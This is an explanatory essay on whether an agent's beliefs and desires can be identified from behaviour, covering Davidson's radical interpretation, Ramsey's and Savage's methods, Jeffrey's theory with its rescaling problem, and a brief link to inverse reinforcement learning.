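# Can beliefs and desires be identified from behaviour? Radical interpretation, joint individuation and inverse reinforcement learning

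## Why one action fits many pairs of beliefs and desires

Identifying beliefs and desires from behaviour means working out, from what an agent does, how it takes the world to be and how it wants the world to be. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a computer program. In *Belief identification by proxy*, the economist Tsakas (2025) traces the problem in decision theory to work by Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage between 1931 and 1954 on reading people's degrees of belief from their choices. Philosophers of mind took it up in the 1970s, when Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter who began with no knowledge of a person's mind could work out what that person believes, desires and means. AI researchers face the problem when they try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

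An action comes from a belief and a desire working together, so different pairs can lead to the same action. Someone who takes an umbrella presumably thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry. But someone who wanted to get rained on, and believed that carrying an umbrella brings rain, would take one too. Most people would dismiss this second explanation at once, but it still accounts for the act, and less far-fetched alternatives are much harder to dismiss.

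### The umbrella

Belief and desire are both attitudes to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain are different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers (2025) gives the standard vocabulary in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A *credence* is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1, so an agent with a credence of 0.25 in rain gives rain one chance in four. *Utility* is a numerical measure of desire, and it is higher for what the agent prefers. As Chalmers notes, desire has no obvious absolute scale, so the zero and the unit are a matter of choice, much as they are with temperature.

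An agent choosing under uncertainty does not know which *state* the world is in (rainy or dry, say). Each act has a consequence in each state. To find an act's *expected utility*, one multiplies the utility of its consequence in each state by the agent's credence in that state, then adds the results. In the usual model, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that an agent about to go for a walk will pay at most 2 units of money for an umbrella. The umbrella would keep her perfectly dry, and a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to her whatever the weather. One explanation is that she has a credence of 0.2 in rain and would lose 10 units of utility by getting wet. Going without an umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, and buying one at price c has an expected utility of −c, so she buys whenever c is below 2. Another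 explanation is that she has a credence of 0.4 in rain and would lose 5 units by getting wet, which leads to the same limit because 0.4 × 5 is also 2.

Changing the price of the umbrella does not distinguish the two kinds of agent, because both buy at every price below 2 and refuse at every price above it. An agent with a credence of 0.8 and a loss of 2.5 would do the same. The philosophical article *Radical interpretation and decision theory* makes the general point that, in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, preferences fix the products of probability and utility but not each factor separately. Davidson and Lewis both drew on Jeffrey's version.

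### Why a bet on rain may not help

Ann and Bea would make the same choices about buying umbrellas, but we can tell them apart by offering each a ticket whose value does not depend on how much she minds getting wet. The ticket pays 1 unit of money if it rains and nothing otherwise. Ann, with a credence of 0.4 in rain, will pay up to 0.4 for it, while Bea, with a credence of 0.2, will pay up to 0.2.

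It does so because money is worth the same to each of them in rain as in dry weather. Cal shares Bea's credence of 0.2 and her loss of 10, but a unit of money is worth 2 to Cal in the rain and 0.75 when it is dry. Cal might, for example, need cash for a taxi on a wet day and have little to spend it on when it is fine. The ticket's expected value to Cal is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Paying one unit for it lowers Cal's expected utility by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so Cal, too, will pay up to 0.4.

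| Agent | Credence in rain | Loss from getting wet | Worth of a unit of money, rain / dry | Top price, umbrella | Top price, ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 5 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bea | 0.2 | 10 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cal | 0.2 | 10 | 2 / 0.75 | 2 | 0.4 |

Ann and Cal agree about more than umbrellas and tickets. They agree about every act whose results depend on the weather, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Let p(s) be an agent's credence in state s, and let u(s, x) be the utility of consequence x in that state. Take any other credence p′ that gives every state a positive probability, and define new utilities by

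u′(s, x) = p(s)u(s, x) / p′(s).

An act f leads to the consequence f(s) in state s. Summing over the states, its expected utility under the new pair is

Σ p′(s)u′(s, f(s)) = Σ p′(s) · p(s)u(s, f(s)) / p′(s) = Σ p(s)u(s, f(s)),

which is its expected utility under the old pair. The new credence cancels. Cal is what Ann becomes when p(rain) = 0.4 gives way to p′(rain) = 0.2: utilities in rain go up by a factor of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and utilities when dry fall to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of what they were. Ann's loss of 5 from a soaking becomes Cal's loss of 10, and her steady valuation of money becomes Cal's uneven one.

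This is a far larger freedom than the choice of a zero and a unit for utility, because the multiplier differs from state to state. It can even reverse which state the agent considers more likely. Ann thinks rain less likely than dry weather. If we set p′(rain) = 0.7 and multiply her utilities by about 0.57 in rain and by 2 in dry weather, we describe someone who thinks rain more likely but chooses exactly as Ann does. Tsakas shows that even a complete record of an agent's choices among such acts is compatible with every credence of this sort, unless we assume, independently of those choices, that utility does not vary with the state.

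The assumption that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens fails in quite ordinary cases. Tsakas describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in either event, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. But she loves him, and would get more out of money if he were well. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the same indifference implies a credence of about 0.82; if it is worth nine times as much, 0.5. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win, and dreads it so much that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would conclude that she gave that candidate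 no chance.

How much this matters depends on what the credences are for. Either account of the wife predicts which insurance she will buy, since both give the same answer for every policy on offer. Tsakas points out that predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer requires knowing her actual belief. The client who wants to act on the expert's opinion also needs to know what the expert actually believes.

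### What may count as behaviour

So far "behaviour" has meant choices about things like umbrellas and tickets, but the word covers very different amounts of evidence. The smallest amount is a single act. If money is worth the same to the agent in all weathers and she buys an umbrella at 1.5, an observer learns only that her credence in rain times her loss from getting wet is at least 1.5. Seeing whether she buys at each possible price shows that this product is exactly 2.

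A full *policy* is a richer record. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent may face. The umbrella buyer's policy would give how likely she is to buy at each price under each kind of sky. Her dispositions across many environments go further, and include what she would do if the climate were different or if her actions had other effects. No one observes all of these, but they are still facts about behaviour, and some philosophers allow their ideal interpreter to know every one of them.

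With the right kind of further evidence, an observer can tell Ann and Cal apart. Suppose no umbrella is available, but each can pay to walk later, and each believes that this lowers the chance of rain by 0.1. Ann will pay up to 0.5. Cal, who has more to lose from rain, will pay up to about 1.14. Choices that change the odds therefore provide information that bets on fixed odds don't, and economists since Jacques Drèze in 1961 have built methods on them. But here the observer must already know one of Ann and Cal's beliefs, that walking later lowers the chance of rain by 0.1. Many writers have held that the problem can be solved only if the agent can influence the outcome. Baccelli rejects this view in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019).

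Tsakas's own method does not rely on the agent's influence and instead adds a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. Suppose that the paralysed man has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo, and that his wife knows this. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he got. Bets on whether he got the drug, some counting only if he recovers and others only if he does not, should therefore reveal her conditional credences without distortion. Suppose her credence that he got the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. For these to average out at the known 0.5, her credence in recovery must be 0.25. It follows that her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.1, which is what it would have been had there been no trial. The method works, but it still assumes that she does not care which treatment he got once she knows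 whether he has recovered. That is much easier to accept than the doubtful assumption it replaces, that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

An interpreter might also look inside the agent. Chalmers reads Davidson as limiting the interpreter to behaviour, whereas Lewis lets the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. For an AI system, Chalmers also includes the computation the system carries out as evidence.

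### Two distinctions

The question of what beliefs and desires are is different from the question of how anyone finds out about them, though the two are easily confused. *Individuation* concerns the first question: what makes a state the state it is. For example, a debtor is someone who owes money to a creditor. Nobody could grasp either notion without the other, but grasping both doesn't help anyone work out who in a group owes money to whom.

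A quantity is *identifiable* from some data, under stated assumptions, if only one value of it fits. A clerk who learns only that a couple's two bank accounts hold 100 between them cannot identify either balance. If neither account can be overdrawn, each balance must lie between 0 and 100. Each is then *partially identifiable*, because the data narrow it to a known range but not to a single value.

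Lewis's account of belief and desire shows that the two questions can be closely related. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis held that our concepts of belief and desire are defined by the roles these states play in folk psychology, the largely tacit theory people use to explain and predict one another. This is a claim about individuation, but Lewis presented it through the story of an interpreter trying to find out what a man called Karl believes and wants. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* treats the interpreter as a way of dramatising the question of how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind.

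The other distinction, between *underdetermination* and *indeterminacy*, concerns what to conclude when the evidence runs out. In underdetermination, there is a fact that the available evidence doesn't settle, such as whether a coin hidden under a cup shows heads. Indeterminacy means there is no such fact to find. For example, two friends who disagree over whether a man with thinning hair is bald could count every hair on his head and still not settle the dispute.

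The algebra does not settle whether Ann and Cal really have different beliefs and desires. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper on how to read such formulas, contrasts two views. Realists hold that credences are psychologically real and help to cause preferences, so Ann and Cal have different minds even though their choices don't show it. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and that a credence is only a convenient way of describing the pattern in them, so Ann and Cal are one case under two descriptions, and it is a mistake to ask which description is correct.

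Davidson leaned towards the deflationary answer. He compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works well for the choice of a zero and a unit for utility, but badly for the rescaling of credences. Rescaling credences can change whether rain comes out as more likely than not, while switching temperature scales never changes which of two days was hotter. Someone who thinks Ann really does expect dry weather has to treat the ambiguity as underdetermination and look for further evidence or assumptions to remove it.

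### Four responses

Davidson argues that an interpreter can work out an agent's beliefs, desires and the meanings of its words together, provided that the interpreter presumes the agent to be largely rational and largely right about its surroundings (the principle of charity). Lewis and the decision theorists use representation theorems, according to which preferences that obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. Christopher Peacocke addresses individuation, and holds that belief and desire belong to a small family of concepts that can be explained only together, a position he calls local holism. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward function (the formal stand-in for desire) from a policy, and study mathematically exactly which reward functions fit the policy once the agent's beliefs are given.

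## Davidson: rationality and charity fix beliefs, desires and meanings together

Davidson's account begins from a thought experiment by W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider had ever learned. The linguist can observe only which sentences the speakers assent to, which they reject, and what is going on around them at the time. Quine called the task radical translation. It resembles the problem of the umbrella, but here the unknowns that explain a speaker's assent are what she takes the sentence to mean and what she believes. If she assents to "Gavo" on a wet morning, the sentence may mean that it is raining, and she has noticed the rain, or it may mean that it is dry, and she is wrong about the weather. Quine responded with a version of the principle of charity, which limited how wrong a translator may take the speakers to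 be.

Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, compares Quine's project with Davidson's. Quine wanted a manual that would pair the speakers' sentences with the linguist's own, but Davidson wanted a theory that states when the speakers' sentences are true, because someone can know that a German sentence matches a French one without understanding either. Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) deal with meanings and beliefs. His later "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning and Action" (1980) and "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990) add desire.

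### Three unknowns

In *Problems of Rationality*, which includes a revised version of the 1980 essay, Davidson (2004) explains why he could not leave desire out. An interpreter cannot tell that a speaker assents to a sentence without assuming a good deal about her purposes, since she may be lying, joking or reciting a poem. But it is hard to find out what she wants without understanding her words. An economist who infers someone's credences and utilities from her choices among bets assumes that she understands the descriptions of the bets as he does. Davidson had run such experiments himself in the 1950s, and he thought the results were evidence against this assumption. An interpreter also cannot work out what a speaker's words mean without some idea of what she believes. Identifying her beliefs, desires or meanings therefore seems to require already knowing the other two.

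Davidson therefore looked for evidence that an interpreter could gather before knowing a speaker's beliefs, desires or meanings in detail. He chose the attitude of preferring one sentence true rather than another. An interpreter might learn that a speaker would rather have "Gavo" true than "Tibo" without knowing what either sentence means. The speaker's preference depends on what she takes the sentences to mean, what she wants and what she thinks likely, so it is evidence about all three.

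This is still evidence about a mind, and Byrne's *Interpretivism* raises that difficulty for an earlier version of the procedure, which started from the sentences a speaker holds true. Byrne argues that if Davidson studies interpretation because meaning must be open to public view, his evidence should ultimately consist of bodily movements and sounds. Davidson concedes that preferring true is a psychological notion and that nobody can define it in physical terms. He replies that it is a single, fairly simple attitude, and that the rest of the procedure tests whether the interpreter has identified it correctly. An interpreter who mistook something else for preference would get no intelligible results from the later steps.

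### Finding "not both"

Davidson took his model from Frank Ramsey, who showed how to recover both credences and utilities from choices among gambles. But a gamble links an event to a prize (a horse if the coin lands heads, say), and an interpreter cannot know that a speaker takes a sentence to describe such a link until he understands much of her language. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not use gambles. It assigns credences and desirabilities, Jeffrey's name for utilities, to propositions of every kind, and Davidson replaced the propositions with the speaker's own uninterpreted sentences.

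The desirability of a sentence is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. Jeffrey's central axiom concerns two sentences s and t that the speaker is certain are not both true, though she does not rule out both:

des(s or t) = w × des(s) + (1 − w) × des(t),

where w is prob(s), her credence in s, divided by the sum of her credences in s and in t.

The news that one or the other is true is worth the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. Now let t be the negation of s. "s or not-s" is a tautology, true whatever happens, so it is no news at all, and Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. The axiom then reduces to

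prob(s)des(s) + prob(not-s)des(not-s) = 0.

It follows that s and not-s cannot both be good news or both bad news. For example, if the speaker would be glad to hear that it is raining, she cannot also be glad to hear that it isn't.

The interpreter does not yet know how the speaker expresses negation, or which of her sentences are tautologies, but he can search for this pattern. Suppose her language has an unknown connective, ∘, which joins two sentences into one. If ∘ means "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, then s∘s means "not both s and s", or not-s. And q∘(q∘q) means "not both q and not-q", which is a tautology. So the interpreter looks for a connective such that, whenever the speaker prefers s to q∘(q∘q), she ranks s∘s no higher than q∘(q∘q), and whenever she prefers q∘(q∘q) to s, she ranks s∘s no lower than q∘(q∘q). He also checks that the rank of s∘s varies with s,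 which rules out connectives that make s∘s true whatever s is. Davidson's test uses a longer tautology, but Rabinowicz points out that the shorter one is enough. "Not", "and", "or" and every other connective of this logical kind can be defined from "not both", so the interpreter can work out all of them once he has found it.

Davidson found a test of this sort on his third attempt. In the first printing of the 1980 essay, he looked for "neither … nor" and relied on the principle that anyone who prefers p to q must prefer not-q to not-p. That principle fails for anyone who weighs desirability by likelihood. For example, a woman may prefer winning the lottery to winning an even bet with a friend, but also prefer not winning the lottery, which she never expected to win, to not winning the bet. Davidson's second attempt began with "either … or … but not both", and the philosopher Stig Kanger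 showed him why it would not work. Kanger then helped him with the third version, which starts from "not both".

According to Rabinowicz, even this version wrongly admits "neither … nor", which turns q∘(q∘q) into a contradiction. Jeffrey's ranking excludes contradictions, so the test has nothing to compare and the connective passes by default. Requiring that the speaker rank some sentence at least as high as q∘(q∘q) solves this problem. Connectives that depend on more than truth and falsity, such as "it is improbable that both", are harder to exclude. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter treat "not both" as a hypothesis and carry on. If the speaker's other preferences then fit Jeffrey's axioms, the hypothesis was probably right. If they do not, the interpreter can try another connective. This seems a fair answer, and it fits Davidson's view that an interpretation succeeds or fails as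 a whole.

### From preferences to credences

Once the interpreter can recognise negation, the same equation yields the speaker's credences:

prob(s) = 1 / [1 − des(s)/des(not-s)].

Suppose the news of rain would be worth 3 to a farmer, and the news of a dry day −1. Her credence in rain is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the news of a dry day were worth −3, her credence in rain would be 0.5. The more confident she is that something good will happen, the more it disappoints her to learn that it won't.

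The interpreter starts with an order of preference and has no such numbers, but he can already infer from the order which of some sentences the speaker thinks more likely. If two sentences are equally good news, and the negation of the first is worse news than the negation of the second, then the speaker thinks the first more likely. Davidson uses Jeffrey's results to build a scale of credences from many such comparisons, and then a scale of desirabilities.

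The number of comparisons this takes is a serious problem. The theorem behind Jeffrey's method requires that for every consistent proposition there be a stronger one that is also consistent, and that every set of propositions, however large, have a conjunction. Rabinowicz includes a proof that no countable collection can meet both requirements, and the sentences of a language are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. He concludes that Davidson's project fails as it stands because it relies on Jeffrey. An approximate version might work, since Davidson never asked for perfectly precise credences, but someone would have to prove that the theorem holds approximately for a rich enough language, and Davidson never took up that question.

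### Assigning meanings

If these steps succeed, the interpreter knows how likely and how desirable the speaker takes each sentence to be, but not what any of her simple sentences mean. To find out, he watches what happens around her when her credences change. In Davidson's example, the speaker has a high credence in a sentence when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, so the interpreter tentatively takes the sentence to be true if and only if the coffee is ready. Sentences about things that nobody can see directly get their meaning from what she counts as evidence for them. If her credence in a sentence goes up whenever she hears a patter on the roof, that sentence may well be about rain.

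The interpreter cannot list the meanings of sentences one by one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, speakers are finite but understand indefinitely many sentences, so a theory of meaning must derive the meaning of each sentence from a limited stock of parts. To do this, Davidson adapted the logician Alfred Tarski's definitions of truth, which state how the truth of a sentence depends on its names, predicates and connectives.

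The interpreter uses charity to choose between assignments that fit equally well. Suppose the coffee sentence is "Tibo", and in the mornings the speaker would rather have it true than false. On the obvious interpretation, "Tibo" means that the coffee is ready, and she can tell when it is and wants some. But "Tibo" could also mean that the coffee is not ready. Then she believes that it isn't ready exactly when it is, and she hopes every morning that it won't be. When she goes to the pot with a cup, she presumably wants to hold a cup under an empty pot. All her preferences among sentences and her credences in them are compatible with this interpretation, just as the umbrella was compatible with a wish to get wet. The interpreter rejects it on grounds of charity, because it makes her wrong every time about something in plain view and gives her a desire that makes no sense beside her others.

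Charity allows the interpreter to suppose that the speaker sometimes makes mistakes. Davidson considers a learner who says "That's a cow" in front of a bull. She may be wrong about the animal, or she may use "cow" for both sexes. Her other sentences can help the interpreter decide. If she gives up "That's a cow" once she sees that the animal has no udder, she probably uses "cow" only for females and misjudged the bull. If the missing udder makes no difference to her, her word probably covers both sexes. Davidson also thinks it usually matters more to agree with the speaker about what anyone can observe than about what is hidden, and more about general regularities than about particular cases. He admits that it is uncertain how precise these principles can be made.

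### Why charity is not optional

Quine treated charity as a sensible default. Rabinowicz notes that Quine's linguist may ascribe odd ways of thinking to the speakers if this makes the overall account strikingly simpler. Davidson held that charity is a condition of having beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who dropped it would no longer find beliefs or desires.

Davidson's main argument relies on the idea that a belief gets its content partly from its links to many other beliefs. He says that we would not credit someone with the concept of a man if they did not know that fathers are men, or that normal adults have thoughts. If an interpreter says that someone believes there is a man at the door, but also believes that men are a kind of weather and have no bodies, the interpreter no longer has a reason to think that these beliefs are about men. So people can be wrong about something only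 if they also have a background of true beliefs, which settle what the error is about.

Much the same holds for consistency. Davidson compares it with measuring length, which presupposes that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If that failed, we could no longer speak of the rods' lengths. On his view, the laws of logic and decision theory play a similar role when we ascribe beliefs and desires. He grants that people in experiments seldom conform perfectly to decision theory, but adds that they rarely depart from it absurdly.

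People can still be irrational on Davidson's account. In an example he takes from Freud, a man moves a branch from a park path into a hedge, worries on the tram home that it may stick out and hurt someone, and goes back to return it to the path. Davidson supposes that the man also thinks that, all things considered, the trip isn't worth the trouble. The man is then acting against his own judgement, but we can say so only because we have already made sense of his fear for passers-by, his wish to save time and his opinion about which matters more.

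The argument is more convincing against wholesale error than for any particular standard of rationality. Davidson concedes that people do not agree on these standards outside logic and decision theory, and that an interpreter must use his own standards to compare them with someone else's. Two careful interpreters might therefore disagree about whether a speaker has an unusual belief or has been misinterpreted.

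Davidson also needs a premise to get from what interpreters must assume to what minds must be like. He denies that a creature could have beliefs so disorderly that no one could ever identify them. Byrne quotes his claim that what "a fully informed interpreter could know" about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn, and takes it to imply that an ideal interpreter could discover every fact about what people believe. Byrne points out that even this would not explain what makes someone a believer. An ideal interpreter's verdicts might match the facts perfectly without being what the facts consist in. Interpretationism is the stronger claim that having a belief consists in being best interpreted as having it.

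### The shared world

When the coffee becomes ready, light travels from the pot to the speaker's eyes, her nerves fire, and her credence in "Tibo" changes. Why is her sentence about the coffee rather than some other link in this causal chain? Quine tied such sentences to the stimulation of nerve endings, while Davidson tied them to the things that speaker and interpreter can both see. The philosopher Tyler Burge's proposal that a perceptual belief is about its usual cause does not settle the question because, as Davidson replies, the light and the nerve impulses are usual causes too.

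Davidson's own answer is *triangulation*. Two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in view of the other. Different light enters each person's eyes, and they share no nerve impulses, so the nearest common cause of their reactions is the lion. If they are alike enough to find the same things similar, each can connect what he sees with how the other behaves.

Triangulation also allows for the idea of a mistake. Suppose that a tree partly hides the lion and one of the two reacts as he would to a gazelle. He can then check his reaction against the other's. Davidson contrasts this with an octopus trained to pick out the letter W. If it picks a V instead, it has done something its trainers did not want, but that does not show that it has broken any rule of its own. For Davidson, a creature has beliefs only if it can grasp that it might be wrong, and he could not see how a creature could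 acquire that idea alone.

In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas describes triangulation as a development of the principle of charity. Under charity, the interpreter takes the speaker to be mostly right about her surroundings, and triangulation explains which surroundings those are. Triangulation can't settle this alone. When two observers react to a lion, the side of the lion facing them is also a common cause of their reactions, and a nearer one. To show that their word means "lion", an interpreter would have to see how they use it with other words, for example whether they speak of the same lion again after it has turned round. Davidson accepts that triangulation needs a network of concepts around it, and claims only that thought would be impossible without triangulation.

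### Grams, ounces and the urn

Davidson never expected the procedure to single out one interpretation. Within limits, an interpreter can change what he takes a speaker's words to mean if he compensates in the beliefs he ascribes to her. For example, a man who calls an orange-red door "red" may use the word a little more broadly than we do, or he may use it as we do and be slightly wrong about the door. In the 1980 essay, Davidson says that such a choice is no more troubling than whether to weigh something in grams or ounces, and he later makes the same point with the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. The comparison seems right for the door, because nothing of interest depends on which description we choose.

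*Radical interpretation and decision theory* cites Ian Hacking and William Child among the critics who doubt that the indeterminacy is always so shallow, and adds its own example. Preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the products of credence and desirability, so one set of credences might give a speaker's first sentence 0.6 and her second 0.4, while another set that fits her preferences equally well reverses the numbers. If she holds true any sentence to which she gives a credence above about 0.5, her preferences don't settle which of the two she holds true, and charity leads to different meanings depending on which set is used.

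For example, suppose a woman has watched someone put six red balls and four black ones into an urn, and one ball is about to be drawn. She has two sentences, A and B, each the negation of the other. The interpreter has to decide which one means that the ball will be red.

| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A / in B | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Desirability of A / of B | 2 / −3 | 3 / −2 |
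| What A means | The ball will be red | The ball will be black |
| What she hopes for | Red | Black |

On both readings she prefers A to B, and the products of credence and desirability are the same, 1.2 for A and −1.2 for B. She is also rational and right about the urn on both, but the colour she hopes for is different. The readings therefore differ by more than a change of scale, such as the change from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

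Davidson's best reply is that the interpreter should keep watching. Suppose that a red ball is drawn in front of the speaker and she becomes certain of A. A sentence she is certain of is no longer news to her, so it has the desirability of a tautology, and there the rival credences agree, as *Radical interpretation and decision theory* allows. So A means "red", and she was hoping for red. The interpreter can then go back to the moment before the draw. She had seen six red balls and four black, so charity favours a credence of 0.6. Isaac Levi similarly proposed that charity might narrow the indeterminacy while the interpreter is still looking for connectives. Rabinowicz doubts this, because applying charity requires comparing beliefs and the interpreter does not yet know what the speaker believes. This objection is much weaker if the interpreter can revise the early steps once he understands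 some of her sentences.

The reply rules out the reading on which she hoped for black. It works less well against the possibility that she is a pessimist who gave red a probability of only 0.4 despite what she saw, and for whom red would have been worth 3 instead of 2. Her preferences before the draw would have been the same. A charitable interpreter will credit her with the belief that fits her evidence, so he will get her wrong if she really is a pessimist. Davidson could answer that if nothing she ever says or does shows that she is a pessimist, no fact makes her one. A realist about credences will not accept this. The comparison with temperature scales gives the realist no reason to, because it applies here only if there is no further fact about what she expected.

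## Lewis and the decision theorists: reading credences and utilities off preferences

Davidson's interpreter could not rule out the pessimist at the urn because Davidson relied on Jeffrey's theory, which contains no gambles. Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) had described a method that uses gambles and, under the right conditions, lets an observer measure an agent's credences and utilities separately.

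### Ramsey's coin

An agent's choices reflect her credences and utilities only in combination, so Ramsey looked for one credence that he could identify without knowing how much she wants anything.

Ramsey started with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers cake to bread. She can choose a gamble that gives her cake if the coin lands heads and bread if it lands tails, or one that does the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would choose to get the cake on heads. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her credence in heads must be 0.5.

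The observer can then use the coin to compare utilities. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a gamble that pays A on heads and B on tails, and another that pays C on heads and D on tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely in her view,

u(A) + u(B) = u(C) + u(D), or u(A) − u(C) = u(D) − u(B).

So getting A instead of C is worth as much to her as getting D instead of B. The observer can find many equal steps like this, build a scale of utility from them, and then use the scale to measure her credences in other events.

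### The Stanford experiment

Davidson tried this with real money at Stanford in 1954, together with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes 1955) describes the work, which they later developed into a book (1957). They hoped to improve on an experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who had measured the utility of small sums for nine Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard by assuming that each person's credence in an event equalled its objective probability. Davidson and his colleagues pointed out that, as in the umbrella example, the same choices could be explained differently. One could just as well assume that every cent was worth the same and calculate credences from the choices.

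The Stanford experimenters therefore began with an event that could serve as Ramsey's coin, and tested it by swapping the prizes. They gave a loss of 4 cents a utility of −1 and a gain of 6 cents a utility of 1. Next they had to find a larger loss that would make the subject indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or suffering the larger loss. The utility of that loss had to be −3, because the average of 1 and −3 is −1. For someone who valued every cent equally, the loss would be 14 cents. If a subject was indifferent when it was only 11 cents, then going from a loss of 4 cents to a loss of 11 mattered as much to that subject as going from a gain of 6 to a loss of 4.

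Three more indifferences give amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5. The six amounts should be evenly spaced in utility, which gives nine further predictions. For example, an even chance of the amounts worth 5 and −3 should be as good as an even chance of those worth 3 and −1, because both pairs add to 2. Davidson and colleagues thought Mosteller and Nogee had lacked a proper check of this kind. Without one, an experimenter can attach numbers to someone's choices even if the distances between the numbers mean nothing.

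To measure a subject's credence in another event, the experimenters used gambles on that event with prizes whose utilities they had already measured. Suppose the subject is indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain, which has a utility of −1, and a gamble with a utility of 3 if the event happens and −3 if it doesn't. If s is the subject's credence in the event, then 3s − 3(1 − s) = −1, so s is 1/3. The experimenters also tested whether other prizes gave the same credence, as they should.

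They concluded that for some individuals, in suitable circumstances, utility can be measured on a scale where only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. They treated each subject as a separate experiment and did not claim that most people would pass the tests. They described their results on credences as extremely tentative. They did not require credences to add up as probabilities do, because there was some evidence that people's choices often violate this rule. So a subject could pass every test without having credences in decision theorists' strict sense.

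The experiment used small sums of money, and the experimenters assumed that everyone prefers more money to less. Davidson and Suppes then used outcomes other than money in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956). But Ramsey's method works less well for events that matter to the agent. Rain, for example, matters to Cal, who values money more on a wet day.

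### What Savage and Jeffrey deliver

Leonard Savage developed Ramsey's idea into a much more general theorem in 1954. He starts with a set of states of the world and a set of consequences, and treats every assignment of consequences to states as an act. If an agent's preferences among these acts satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine a single set of credences, and determine her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Savage assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which excludes the umbrella rescaling.

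His theorem also requires preferences among acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the agent soaked by rain in every state, including the dry ones. *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and H. Orri Stefánsson, gives a starker example. An agent who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone would have to rank an act that has the same consequence if the meteorite strikes as if humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two of these constant acts are enough, but it is hard to see how there could be even two.

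Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require impossible acts. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and she ranks it alongside propositions about the weather or her career. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. However, even if the agent's preferences satisfy every axiom, they don't determine her credences.

To see why, set the desirability of a tautology at 0, as Davidson did, and choose a number c. Then define new credences and desirabilities by

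prob′(X) = prob(X)(1 + c des(X)),

des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c des(X)).

The only restriction is that 1 + c des(X) must be positive for every proposition X that the agent ranks. If c is 0.5, for example, every ranked proposition must have a desirability above −2.

The new pair represents the same preferences as the old one. Credences add up over mutually exclusive propositions, and so do the products of credence and desirability. Each new credence is the old credence plus c times the corresponding product, so the new credences add up too, and the tautology keeps its credence of 1. The products themselves do not change, so Jeffrey's averaging axiom still holds. As long as 1 + cd is positive, d/(1 + cd) increases with d, so the new desirabilities rank propositions in the same order as the old ones.

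Let X be the proposition that an agent's novel finds a publisher, and Y the proposition that her train is on time. With c = 0.5, the numbers change as follows.

| Proposition | Old credence | New credence | Old desirability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: the novel finds a publisher | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Y: the train is on time | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Not-Y | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.2 | −0.22 |
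| Not-X | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.67 | −1 |

On the original interpretation, she thinks the train is more likely to be on time than the novel is to find a publisher. The new interpretation reverses this but keeps her preferences in the same order. The two readings of the urn are related in the same way, with c = −1/6.

Her credence in a proposition X changes by c × prob(X) × des(X). A positive c therefore raises her credence in whatever she would welcome and lowers it in whatever she would regret. This describes a more hopeful person, who gets less out of good news and minds bad news more. A negative c describes a pessimist. Her credence in a proposition she is neutral about stays the same, so her credence in Ramsey's coin is 0.5 on every interpretation.

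This leaves much less freedom than the umbrella rescaling, where the multiplier could differ in every state. Here only c and the unit of desirability can vary. If an observer knew the agent's exact credence in one thing she cared about, he could work out c and all her other credences. Even learning that she thinks Y more likely than X would rule out every c above 1/3, because the order of X and Y reverses once c exceeds that value.

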